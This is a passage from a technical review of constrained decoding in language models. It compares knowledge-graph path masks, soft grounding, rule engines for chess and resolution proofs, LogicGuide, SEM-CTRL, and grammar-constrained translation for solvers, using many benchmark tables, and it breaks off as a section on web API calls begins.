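*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a trie, but rebuilds it after every triple. At first the trie holds only the triples that mention an entity in the question. For a question about the film *Blue Hawaii*, the model could start with a triple about an actor or one about a location. Once the model writes that the film's featured location is Hawaii, the software adds all the triples that mention Hawaii. Each new triple must share an entity with the question or with an earlier triple, not necessarily the last one, so the chain can branch.

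The mask is off between triples, so the model can comment on what it has found so far. The model turns the mask back on by writing a special marker for the start of a triple.

Li and colleagues put the graph into the prompt with three worked examples, and don't train the model. For the Freebase questions, they first cut the graph down to the 120 triples most similar to the question. The model therefore has the whole reduced graph in its prompt before it chooses a first step, whereas in graph-constrained reasoning the prompt never includes the graph.

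### Main scores

The table shows results from Luo and colleagues. The retrieval system uses trained models to look up likely paths and puts them into the prompt, without a mask.

| System | WebQSP hits | WebQSP F1 | Complex WebQuestions hits | Complex WebQuestions F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 | 30.2 |
| ChatGPT, most common of several reasoned answers | 83.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 48.1 |
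| Best retrieval system | 90.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Graph-constrained reasoning with ChatGPT | 92.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| Graph-constrained reasoning with GPT-4o mini | 92.2 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 61.7 |

The large lead over ChatGPT alone reflects the mask, access to the graph, and training on similar questions. The retrieval system also had graph access and similar training, and the lead over it is 2 to 7 points in hits and about 1 point or less in F1.

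The two-hop limit also shows in the results on Complex WebQuestions. F1 was 62.4 for questions that needed two hops and 43.8 for those that needed three or more, where the trie can't hold the full path. But when Luo and colleagues extended the trie to three or four hops on WebQSP, performance fell. They attribute the drop to the additional irrelevant paths.

To test the method on unfamiliar graphs, the researchers applied the trained model to 100 questions from each of three other sets. With GPT-4o mini as the second model, accuracy rose from 91 to 94 percent on common-sense questions and from 75 to 79 percent on medical ones, gains of three and four questions.

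### What changes when the mask is off

None of the comparisons in the table isolates the effect of the mask. To measure it, Luo and colleagues switched off the mask in their trained model and left the rest of the system in place. Accuracy fell on WebQSP. It hardly changed on Complex WebQuestions, but the share of correct answers there with a grounded path fell from 100 to 48.1 percent.

In one example, the question was where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the mask, the model wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, but then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". The answer can't have come from the path, so the model presumably recalled it from training. With the mask, the model gave Mobile in both the path and the answer.

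The 100 percent figure is guaranteed because the trie contains only paths from the graph, so a lower figure would indicate a software fault. The result without the mask is more informative, because 51.9 percent of the correct answers came with a path that isn't in the graph. Some of those paths may contain true facts that Freebase lacks.

The ratio also leaves out the questions the system answered incorrectly, about a quarter of Complex WebQuestions. With the mask on, those wrong answers also come with paths that exist in the graph, so a user can't tell whether an answer is right by checking that its path exists.

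Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the same prompts and found a small but consistent gain in accuracy. The table gives the share of questions whose top prediction was right. 2WikiMultihop is a third dataset, in which every question needs at least two hops.

| Model | Test set | Answer only | Chain of triples, no mask | Chain of triples, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Complex WebQuestions | 67.1% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
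| Gemma 2 9B | Complex WebQuestions | 60.7% | 67.5% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Complex WebQuestions | 67.4% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2WikiMultihop | 54.6% | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2WikiMultihop | 58.9% | 80.0% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2WikiMultihop | 50.9% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

The mask added 2 to 3 points in every row. On 2WikiMultihop, simply writing out the triples added 21 to 29 points, so most of the benefit came from reasoning in steps. The mask also eliminated triples that were absent from the graph or unconnected to the rest of the chain, which made up 11 to 20 percent of the triples without it.

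A third experiment found a much larger effect. In *Reason-Align-Respond* (Shen, Wang and Xia, 2025), a model first reasons freely in ordinary language, then writes a masked path through the graph that follows the same steps. Another model answers from both, and GPT-4o mini combines several such attempts. The full system scored 91.0 hits and 84.8 F1 on Complex WebQuestions, but F1 fell to 48.9 without the mask. Without it, 44 percent of the correct answers also came with an invented path, which is similar to what Luo and colleagues found.

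The two accuracy results are hard to reconcile. Luo and colleagues measured hits, which can stay level while F1 falls. The systems also use their paths differently. Shen and colleagues turn each path into a query, so "the US borders Mexico" also retrieves Canada, and a path with an invented relation would retrieve nothing. This difference probably explains part of the drop, but removing the query step alone lowered F1 only to 71.7. The rest remains unexplained without hit rates for the unmasked version.

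### Where the accuracy comes from

Luo and colleagues also varied the model that writes the paths, while keeping the decoding mask in place and using ChatGPT to write the final answer. Scores on WebQSP ranged from 28 to 93, even though all the paths were grounded in the knowledge graph.

| Model that writes the paths | Preparation | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 28.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Examples in the prompt | 33.24 |
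| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 38.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Examples in the prompt | 41.13 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Fine-tuned | 87.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 92.74 |

A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters scored more than twice as high as a 70-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. The mask guarantees that a path exists in the graph, but the model still has to pick a relevant one, which it learned to do through fine-tuning. The four versions without fine-tuning scored lower than ChatGPT did without a graph (59.3), apparently because real but irrelevant facts led them away from answers they would otherwise have given.

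The mask may also have made the choice harder for untrained models, because they had to write Freebase's own relation names, such as "people.person.children", which they would rarely produce unprompted. They therefore probably assigned little probability to the allowed outputs, and in that case masking can badly distort the outputs' relative probabilities.

There are also ways to help a model choose a path without training it. In *Decoding on Graphs*, untrained models with the graph in their prompts answered 90 to 93 percent of WebQSP questions correctly under a mask. Li and colleagues had removed questions whose answers the graph lacked. When a trained retriever first narrowed the graph to a better selection of facts, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Complex WebQuestions rose from 76.1 to 84.7 percent, a larger gain than the mask had brought.

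### Paths that exist but prove nothing

Luo and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is. Without the mask, the model invented a parent for one of his children and gave that person's name. With the mask, it wrote this path:

Niall Ferguson → children → Thomas Ferguson → parents → Ayaan Hirsi Ali

Both triples are in Freebase, and Ayaan Hirsi Ali is the right answer. But the path shows only that the two have a child together, and people can have children without being married. For someone with children from two relationships, the same pattern could equally lead to a former partner.

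The training data may encourage such shortcuts, because a shortest path between a question and its answer counts as a good example even if its relations have little to do with the question. The example in the paper's definition of a path has a similar problem. Alice's husband is Charlie's father, and the paper infers that Alice could be Charlie's mother, but she could also be his stepmother.

Grounded paths can also lead to wrong answers. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system followed a real path about her government position and answered "Queensland" instead of the electoral district of South Brisbane. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to grade the logical coherence of their paths from 1 to 5, where 4 allows for minor assumptions or weak steps. The average was 3.9.

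Li and colleagues measured relevance more directly, using the reference paths that 2WikiMultihop provides for many questions. They calculated an F1 score for the overlap between the model's triples and the reference triples. With the mask on, every triple was legal, but this score was only 69 to 80 percent. For questions with more than two hops, the mask raised the score from 66.8 to 79.9 percent with Llama but only from 68.1 to 68.8 percent with Gemma.

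*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other systems that keep the hard constraint and add further checks. FiDeLiS selects connected candidates that are also relevant to the question. OntGQA uses an ontology, a set of rules about which types of entity each relation can join. Conformal Path Reasoning produces sets of paths with a statistical guarantee of coverage if new questions resemble the ones used for calibration. Liu and colleagues point out that none of these checks shows that a path fits the question. For example, a type check would accept the path from Ferguson to his child's other parent, since all three are people.

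### When the graph lacks the fact

A mask built from a graph blocks true statements that the graph doesn't contain. Luo and colleagues give the example of a question asking who plays Ken Barlow in the British television series *Coronation Street*. Freebase had no triple linking the character to the actor, William Roache, so no legal path could reach him. Step 4 leaves the answer unmasked, so the model could still have named Roache from memory, but it answered "Ken Barlow".

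Li and colleagues excluded questions with no answer in the reduced graph because they wanted to measure reasoning over graphs. They had noticed that models used their own knowledge when the graph held no plausible answer. They probably excluded many questions. Luo and colleagues list 3,531 test questions for Complex WebQuestions, and Li and colleagues used 2,617. If both started from the same set, the exclusion removed about a quarter of the questions.

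Li and Song prove that no rule based only on the graph can avoid this problem. Suppose the graph contains the link from Lou Seal to the Giants but no World Series result. In one possible world the Giants last won in 2014, and in another they didn't. The graph is the same in both, so any fixed rule must either accept the 2014 claim in both worlds, including the one where it is false, or reject it in both, including the one where it is true. A better search algorithm can't help, because the graph lacks the information needed to tell the two worlds apart.

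The risk that a path is missing a fact grows with the number of hops. If each required fact has a 90 percent chance of being in the graph, independently of the others, a path of three facts has only a 73 percent chance of being complete. In practice, gaps tend to cluster. For instance, if the software fails to recognize the entity in the question, it can't reach any of the facts connected to that entity.

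### Soft grounding

Li and Song recommend soft grounding for incomplete graphs. It penalizes a reasoning path that the graph doesn't support, much as a soft penalty lowers the probability of a token, but it doesn't rule the path out. If the original model gives a path ρ the probability p(ρ), soft grounding gives it a probability proportional to

p(ρ) × exp(−λ E(ρ))

Here E(ρ) measures how poorly the path matches the graph, and λ sets the graph's weight. With λ = 0, the graph has no influence. Capping E for unsupported paths keeps their probabilities above zero, while paths that conflict with reliable facts get a larger penalty. As with soft penalties on tokens, a very large penalty amounts to a hard constraint.

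As an invented example, suppose the graph lists the Giants' 2012 title but not the one from 2014, and the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the path that ends in 2014 and 0.2 to the path that ends in 2012. A hard constraint allows only 2012. With a total penalty λE of 1, the unsupported 2014 path has a weight of 0.8 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.29 against 0.20 for 2012, so 2014 still has a probability of about 60 percent. With a penalty of 3, its probability falls to about 17 percent. The two paths are equally likely when the penalty is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4.

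The same calculation would protect a false answer just as strongly if the model assigned it a high probability. Soft grounding is no better than a hard rule at distinguishing a true claim that is missing from the graph from an invented one. Its advantage is that it leaves open the possibility that the missing claim is true, so the system can search again, check another source or decline to answer.

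Li and Song accept hard constraints when the graph is complete for the relation in question, as a company's list of its own products might be. They also accept them when an outside authority can settle doubtful cases, or when the rule concerns syntax or safety instead of truth. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well soft grounding works or how to set the penalty.

### Experiments on incomplete graphs

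Recent experiments measure how missing facts affect accuracy, though mostly in systems without token masks. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) used versions of Freebase with 40 percent of the triples on the correct paths deleted. They tested Think-on-Graph, in which a model explores the graph by choosing among existing links, and their own system, which can also propose missing links. The table shows the share of Complex WebQuestions that each model answered correctly.

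| Model | No graph | Existing links, complete graph | Existing links, 40% removed | Proposed links, complete graph | Proposed links, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.1% | 47.2% | 37.9% | 64.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4 | 55.5% | 71.0% | 56.1% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 80.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 68.8% |

For GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, the deletions removed nearly all the benefit of following existing links. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with no graph at all. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost only about 4 points when links were missing, compared with 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4, perhaps because the two newer models could fill more gaps from memory. The comparison is only indirect evidence about masks, since Think-on-Graph lets the model answer from memory when its search fails. Graph-constrained reasoning does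 not constrain the answer either, but the Ken Barlow case shows that the model may not take advantage of this.

El Khatib and Difallah dropped the restriction to existing links because one missing fact can break a whole path. Their system first identifies the relations typical of an entity's type. For instance, a person usually has a place of education, even if the graph doesn't list one. A separate statistical model, trained on the graph, then ranks entities that could complete the missing triple, and the language model picks from the top candidates. On WebQSP with 40 percent of the triples removed, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 77.6 percent with this step and 62.0 percent without it.

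A predicted link is a guess, so a path that uses one is no longer grounded. Most of the system's remaining errors occurred because the right entity wasn't among the candidates. In a test with Wikidata, the system had a lower F1 than StructGPT, which relies on the facts present, when the graph was complete (0.71 versus 0.81). It had a higher F1 when facts were missing (0.52 versus 0.40).

*Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (Wang, Wang and Yu, 2026) abandons following links one at a time for the same reason. In its example, a graph has no direct link between Alan Turing and Bletchley Park, where he worked on codebreaking, but the surrounding facts connect them because Turing belonged to Hut 8 and Hut 8 was at Bletchley Park. A neural network converts the whole neighbourhood into vectors. A small language model uses these vectors and the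 question to select relevant entities, and a larger model then answers. The vectors are called soft prompts, but they are unrelated to soft grounding because no formula weighs the graph against the model's own probabilities.

Wang and colleagues compared this system with others on three incomplete test sets, with GPT-5.2 as the common model.

| Test set | Following existing links | Neighbourhood as text | Neighbourhood as vectors |
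|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about facts newer than the graph | 58.6% | 62.7% | 65.5% |
| Complex WebQuestions, 40% removed | 59.2% | 64.3% | 68.6% |
| WebQSP, 40% removed | 70.2% | 80.6% | 83.9% |

The first row is the most realistic because its graph is out of date rather than artificially thinned. Even there, reading the neighbourhood as a whole beat following links by 4 to 7 points. However, the system doesn't guarantee that an answer is based on the graph. When the evidence is insufficient, the larger model may answer from its own knowledge, and the scores don't show how often it did.

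### Checking answers afterwards, and false facts

Another option is to let the model generate answers without constraints and check them against the graph afterwards. In *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA*, Kitzelmann (2026) marks each condition in a question as satisfied, violated or unknown. Suppose a user asks for drugs that treat a disease but don't cause a certain side effect. If the graph lists the side effect for a drug, the software rejects that drug. If the graph has no record that the drug treats the disease, that condition is unknown, and the drug stays on the list with less support.

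On a biomedical graph, this check raised the share of right answers in the candidate lists from 17 to 62 percent for questions of this kind. With 10 percent of the relevant links deleted, the share rose only to 53 percent, because some unsuitable drugs no longer had a recorded side effect. The check removed no right answers in either case, but this was guaranteed because the graph contained no errors and the software rejected only clear violations. Kitzelmann built the candidate lists artificially, so the gain on a real model's answers could be quite different.

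For questions that asked only which drugs treat a disease, the share rose only from 66 to 70 percent. The check could remove answers of the wrong type, such as a gene, but not a drug that lacked a supporting link. A hard path constraint would have blocked that drug, even if it was an effective treatment.

False facts in the graph are a problem for both approaches. Kitzelmann warns that wrong triples can make the check reject right answers. A mask would enforce the error from the start. If Freebase gave JaMarcus Russell's birthplace as Tampa, the mask would allow the false path and block the true one, and 100 percent of paths would still count as grounded.

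## Experiments that allow only legal moves or valid inference steps

The quality of a mask built from a knowledge graph depends on the facts someone has recorded. In chess and formal logic, a program can work out every legal step from the rules, so none are missing. Several groups have used such programs to control what a model writes.

### A rule engine in place of a parser

Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, keep the usual decoding loop but replace the parser with a rule engine. Instead of open brackets, the engine tracks the state of the problem, such as the position of the chess pieces or the set of statements proved so far. It finds the allowed tokens as follows:

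1. List every step that the rules permit in the current state.
2. Keep the steps that begin with whatever the model has already written of its next step.
3. Allow each token that continues at least one of them.
4. When a step is complete, update the state.

The logic example uses resolution, a proof method for statements that are either true or false. A number stands for a statement, a minus sign for "not" and a plus sign for "or", so the clause `(-1 + 2)` means that statement 1 is false or statement 2 is true. If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, resolution removes that pair and joins what remains into one clause. From `(1)` and `(-1 + 2)` it derives `(2)`. To prove that a set of assumptions is contradictory, the model must derive the empty clause, which is always false.

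Suppose the assumptions are `(1)`, `(-1 + 2)` and `(-2)`. Only two new clauses are possible: `(2)`, from the first pair, and `(-1)`, from the second and third assumptions. If each symbol is one token, the engine gives these masks:

| Written so far | Allowed next tokens |
|---|---|
| nothing | `(` |
| `(` | `2` or `-` |
| `(2` | `)` |
| `(-` | `1` |
| `(-1` | `)` |

If the model writes `(2)`, the engine adds it to the proved clauses. The model can then resolve `(2)` with `(-2)` to get the empty clause and finish the proof, or it can write `(-1)` first. The engine can also block a second `(2)`, since repeating a clause adds nothing.

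The engine would never allow `(1 + 2)` here because no resolution step produces it, even though the clause is true whenever `(1)` is true. The mask therefore excludes some true statements along with the false ones.

### Legal moves and lost games

Ma and Hu first show why a model might need such an engine. In a casual game against the chess program Stockfish, ChatGPT-5 played a solid opening, but on move 30 it tried to capture a rook by moving its own rook through a bishop.

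In the main test, nine open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, played against Stockfish at five difficulty levels. Each model played 20 games per level with the mask and 20 without it.

| How the game ended | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal move by the model | 897 | 0 |
| Checkmate by Stockfish | 3 | 898 |
| Draw | 0 | 2 |

Without the mask, the models made about five legal moves on average before an illegal one. With it, they made no illegal moves but won no games, even against Stockfish at its lowest level, where it chooses moves more randomly.

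Two features of the test probably made the models look worse than they were. The models had to write each move immediately, without reasoning first. The test also accepted only one chess notation, so it counted a legal move written another way as illegal. The 897 failures therefore include both formatting errors and mistakes about the board position.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) also separates the legality of moves from their quality. In positions unlike those in its training data, every GPT model tested made illegal moves at least 70 percent of the time. When the researchers left illegal moves out of the score, the models played fairly well in positions with familiar patterns. A mask would have removed the illegal moves, but the models would still have been unfamiliar with the positions unlike their training data.

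### Proofs that succeed and proofs that wander

The proof test used the pigeonhole problem, which asks for a proof that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. This is obvious to people, but the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n. Models could write comments between steps, and the mask applied only to the clauses.

| Holes | Attempts per model | No mask | Mask |
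|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Many models succeeded in some attempts | All nine models, every attempt |
| 2 | 50 | No model succeeded | All nine models, every attempt |
| 3 | 20 planned | No model succeeded | Experiment not completed |

With three holes, there were too many possible clauses for the engine to list. Ma and Hu therefore made the mask end each clause as soon as it was complete and legal. A longer clause would only be weaker, since adding alternatives to an "or" rules out fewer possibilities. With this shortcut, Qwen2.5 7B completed the proof. ChatGPT-5, without a mask, produced 74 sound steps and then a contradiction it hadn't derived.

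These gains are much larger than those from format constraints, partly because the basic resolution engine removes errors without removing useful proofs. It blocks every unsound proof and permits every proof made of new, non-trivial resolution steps.

The engine also does part of the reasoning. A few statements can form only finitely many clauses, so a program that keeps adding new ones will eventually derive the contradiction. Even random choices would derive it if the token limit allowed enough steps. A comparison with random legal steps would show how much the models contributed.

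Qwen2.5 7B's proofs for three holes suggest that it often chose poorly. All were sound, but the shortest had 126 clauses and the longest 627, so the longest had at least 501 more than it needed. *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (2025) offers a way to measure this kind of waste. It treats a proof as a path from the assumptions to the goal and calls the shortest path the most efficient. A soundness check examines each step but not whether the steps lead toward the goal.

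Long proofs also slow the decoder, because every new clause can combine with the earlier ones. The model wrote 24.7 tokens per second on the 126-clause proof but only 5.5 on the 627-clause proof. The delay was small for shorter proofs. Ma and Hu plan to use a more efficient proof system, and they acknowledge that ordinary solvers already handle logic problems with millions of variables.

### LogicGuide and the problem of stating the premises

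Chess and pigeonhole problems reach the model in a form that a program can read. Most reasoning problems arrive as sentences, and someone has to translate them first. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, gave this job to the model itself. Their tool, LogicGuide, was an early use of a theorem prover inside the decoder:

1. The model rewrites each assumption as a formal statement between double square brackets. The mask enforces the notation but can't check the meaning.
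2. The model states the claim to prove or disprove.
3. When the model opens an inference block, a theorem prover called Peano lists every conclusion that follows in one step, and the mask allows only those.
4. The mask turns off, and the model restates the conclusion in ordinary words before it continues.

The researchers tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B on true-or-false questions that take one to five steps. One set, PrOntoQA, includes rules that match common sense, rules that contradict it and rules about invented creatures, such as "Every wumpus is feisty". With LogicGuide, the two GPT models answered almost all the PrOntoQA questions correctly. Their accuracy on ProofWriter, a set with randomly generated rules, rose from about chance to 80 percent.

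On 60 new questions about which calendar actions a set of rules permits or forbids, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 61.6 to 80.0 percent, a gain of about eleven questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 66.7 to 78.3 percent, a gain of about seven.

LogicGuide also reduced the influence of the models' prior beliefs. For example, if some librarians are happy and some happy people are healthy, it doesn't follow that some librarians are healthy. Unguided models tended to accept such arguments because their conclusions sound plausible. With the guide, the GPT models judged nearly all of them correctly.

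LLaMA 13B's accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on PrOntoQA problems with false or fictional rules. It fell on problems that could be answered with common sense alone and on ProofWriter, where the model often formalized the assumptions inconsistently.

A valid proof can reach a false conclusion if a premise is wrong. Suppose a problem says no cat is loud and Sam is a cat. If the model leaves out the negation, Peano will list "Sam is loud" as a valid inference, and later steps will build on the error. Poesia and colleagues found that guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6 percent of solutions, mostly because of a missing negation.

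Misstated premises more often stopped the proof. LLaMA might write "sees" in one assumption and "see" in another, and the prover treats the two as unrelated. When no inferences remained, the guide returned the word "nothing", and in 78 percent of those cases the model declined to answer, which is easier for a user to deal with than a confident error. Unguided models usually guessed and presented the guess as a conclusion. Of these, only GPT-3.5 Turbo ever declined, in 9 percent of its answers.

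The 1.6 percent figure probably depends on the test questions. The sentences in PrOntoQA come from logical formulas, so each has an obvious translation back into a formula. A model has more ways to mistranslate ordinary text.

### SEM-CTRL: rules combined with search

In LogicGuide, the model chose among the valid steps. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) added a search for steps that lead to the goal. Its main test was Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a robot hand must rearrange coloured blocks into a required stack.

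An answer set grammar defines the legal moves by attaching logical conditions to the rules of an ordinary context-free grammar. The context-free rule for "pick up" accepts the name of any block, and the conditions require that the hand be empty and that the block be on the table with nothing on top of it. A list of background facts gives the starting position. A plan that picks up a block and puts it straight back down meets every condition but makes no progress.

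To find plans that reach the goal, SEM-CTRL uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations and learns from the results:

1. Choose a next token by combining the masked probability with the average score of earlier plans that used it.
2. Complete the plan under the mask.
3. Give it a score of 1 if it reaches the goal, or a penalty that grows with its estimated distance from the goal and its length.
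4. Update the averages along that path and start again, for up to 200 plans.

The table gives results on 600 Blocksworld problems. The first four rows show models that wrote a plan without a mask.

| System | Plan is legal | Plan reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| o1-preview | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| o4-mini | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| SEM-CTRL with Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 74.0% |
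| SEM-CTRL with Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 90.3% |
| SEM-CTRL with Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 96.8% |

With SEM-CTRL, the 70-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the reasoning models, and its differences from o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 aren't statistically significant. It scored 100 percent on six other tasks, including small Sudokus and strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. All three reasoning models scored 75 percent on a graph-colouring task, but the published figures suggest that this task had only eight problems.

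SEM-CTRL had the rules and starting position in executable form, a score for every attempt and many attempts per problem, whereas the reasoning models had a description in words. A conventional planning program with SEM-CTRL's information could solve these puzzles without a language model.

A smaller experiment on 50 of the problems separates the effect of the constraint from the effect of the search. In "best of many", the model writes many plans and the software keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows the share of plans that reached the goal.

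| Model and method | No constraint | Grammar only | Grammar and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, one plan | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 1B, best of many | 6% | 6% | 56% |
| Llama 1B, tree search | 12% | 38% | 76% |
| Llama 70B, one plan | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Llama 70B, best of many | 66% | 66% | 90% |
| Llama 70B, tree search | 46% | 62% | 98% |

With the rules alone, the small model solved three more problems and the large one five more. Search alone also left the small model at 12 percent. Combining the two raised it to 76 percent, because the rules kept the search from trying illegal plans. Simply drawing many legal plans and keeping the best gave most of that gain.

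The mask also makes a plan's legality weaker evidence that the plan is correct, because it removes illegal moves, which had been a useful sign that the model was failing. When Llama 70B wrote one plan per problem without the constraint, 40 percent of the plans were legal and 30 percent reached the goal, so three in four legal plans were correct. With the constraint, every plan was legal but only two in five were correct.

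Fine-tuning on example plans helped the 1-billion-parameter model choose better steps. The model still solved at most 16 percent of the problems with a single unconstrained plan. Under SEM-CTRL, however, fine-tuning reduced the average number of complete plans it had to try from 71 to 13, and accuracy rose to as much as 90 percent.

Checking the rules added an average of 36 seconds to the model's running time per Blocksworld problem and 123 seconds on the string tasks. But the system generated fewer tokens than o4-mini, about 590 per Blocksworld problem compared with 1,545.

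### Translating a problem for a solver

In a simpler arrangement, a solver does all the inference. The model only translates the problem into formulas, and a grammar restricts its output to valid notation. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers* (Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski, 2025) tested this with 13 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using the logic problems in FOLIO and 1,000 arithmetic problems from GSM-Symbolic. The table shows averages over the 13 models, calculated from the published scores.

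| Test | Examples in prompt | Solver can run it, no mask | Solver can run it, mask | Right, no mask | Right, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 0 | 19% | 72% | 11% | 30% |
| FOLIO | 5 | 42% | 71% | 24% | 32% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0 | 13% | 98% | 6% | 16% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 5 | 74% | 99% | 27% | 27% |

With the mask, the models always produced many more formulas that the solver could run. The gain in right answers was smaller, and it disappeared on arithmetic when the prompt had five examples. The gap was widest for Llama 3.2 1B. With two examples in the prompt, the mask raised its share of runnable arithmetic formulas from 27 to 98 percent, but its share of right answers only from 1 to 2 percent.

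Even some of the gains on FOLIO may not reflect better translations. With the mask and no examples, 57 percent of Llama 3.2 1B's translations ran and 19 percent gave the right verdict, a third of those that ran. FOLIO has three possible verdicts, so guessing would do about as well. The gain for Gemma 2 9B is more convincing. The mask raised its accuracy from 23 to 51 percent, while the share of right verdicts among translations that ran stayed at about 56 percent, so the mask had fixed the notation of translations that were otherwise as good as the rest.

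Some larger models did worse with the mask. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 57 to 38 percent on arithmetic with two examples, although nearly all its formulas already ran without it. Raspanti and colleagues suggest that the mask distorted the model's distribution. Another possible cause is the grammar, which allowed only the four basic operations and no functions, so it may have blocked formulas the model would otherwise have written. *BenchCLAMP* (2022) found that constraints sometimes lowered accuracy in similar translation tasks and attributed this to grammars that didn't cover every case.

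One wrong symbol can change a formula's meaning. In an example from *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021), GPT-3 had to translate a request for "meetings that are not attended by alice". Its constrained formula used "=" instead of "!=", which selected the meetings that Alice did attend. When the grammar instead described a restricted form of English, the model kept the word "not" and translated the request correctly. A notation closer to the model's usual language may therefore reduce such errors. Letting the model reason freely before translating may also help, as Banerjee and colleagues found with CRANE on FOLIO.

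A solver can also detect some translation errors by itself. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), if the model's formulas contradict each other, the solver finds the smallest set that can't all be true and sends it back for correction. For a seating plan, that set might include one formula that puts Ann beside Bo and another that rules this out. The solver can't detect a mistranslation that is consistent, such as seating Ann beside the wrong person throughout. Translation was faithful in most of the domains tested but failed in one. Written reasoning without a solver was hard to beat on accuracy. The solver's main advantage was that it could prove that a solution was the best possible or that none existed.

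### Inconsistency in ordinary prose

All these engines need a list of legal next steps, which ordinary prose doesn't have. A sentence can have several meanings, an argument can depend on facts everyone takes for granted, and there are countless acceptable ways to continue. Poesia and colleagues say that LogicGuide is difficult to apply to general language for this reason, and expect it to suit fields with more regular arguments, such as law.

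Their own test includes a case where the unmasked text between formal steps was inconsistent. From the premises of one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam, a snake, is also a sheep. In the next sentence, generated without a mask, it wrote that this contradicted Sam being a snake and ended its attempt, although nothing in the problem's rules made the two contradictory. The theorem prover guaranteed that the inference was valid but did not constrain the model's unmasked comment on it.

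Checking a step after the model has written it is easier than listing every legal step in advance. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the model makes one small claim at a time, such as that Alice owns the cat, and a program rejects any claim that contradicts those it has already accepted. One version also directs the model to the open question with the fewest remaining answers, to encourage steps that are useful as well as consistent. That version solved 97 percent of 35 logic puzzles, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved none of them. The 35 came from a collection of 1,000, so the gap may not be typical. The advantage didn't carry over to algebra problems, which have fewer interlocking conditions.

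A consistency check is also weaker than a soundness check. The claim that Alice owns the cat passes if nothing yet rules it out, even if nothing implies it. The program can compare claims only because the model writes them in a fixed form.

*KCTS* (2023) handles unrestricted text by replacing the rule engine with a trained classifier. While the model writes, the classifier estimates how well each possible continuation agrees with a reference text, and a tree search favours the continuations with high scores. The classifier can be wrong, so the method doesn't guarantee that the output agrees with the reference.

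Researchers can also use the engine only for training. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions and then tested it without a guide on ReClor, a set of reading and reasoning questions from standardized exams. Accuracy was 52.5 percent before training, 58.3 percent after training on unguided solutions and 65 percent after training on solutions written with LogicGuide. The model never used formal notation in its exam answers, so whatever it had learned carried over to prose. But the test scored only the model's choice among four options, so an answer could count as correct even if the reasoning before it was contradictory.

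## Evidence from API calls and data extraction

Most practical uses of constrained decoding are less ambitious than proving theorems, such as calling a function in another program or copying facts from a document into named fields. A specification or schema usually lists the allowed names already, so software can build the mask from it.

### From an API description to a mask

A web API is a set of addresses at which a program accepts requests over the internet. Each endpoint combines an address with a method, such as GET for reading data or POST for sending it, and takes its own parameters. Many companies describe their endpoints in OpenAPI, a standard machine-readable format. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) presents software that turns these descriptions into regular expressions, which constrain a model while it writes a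 request in JavaScript.

The rules narrow the choice in stages. Once the model has written `axios.get(`, which opens a GET request, the mask allows only endpoints that accept GET. If the model picks Instagram's endpoint for recent posts with a given tag, the mask allows only that endpoint's parameters, such as `count` and `min_tag_id`. It blocks `limit`, a plausible parameter that this endpoint doesn't accept. After `count`, the model must write a number or the name of a variable. The mask also blocks any parameter the model has already written, and it keeps the parameter list open until all required parameters are present.

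### Which errors disappear

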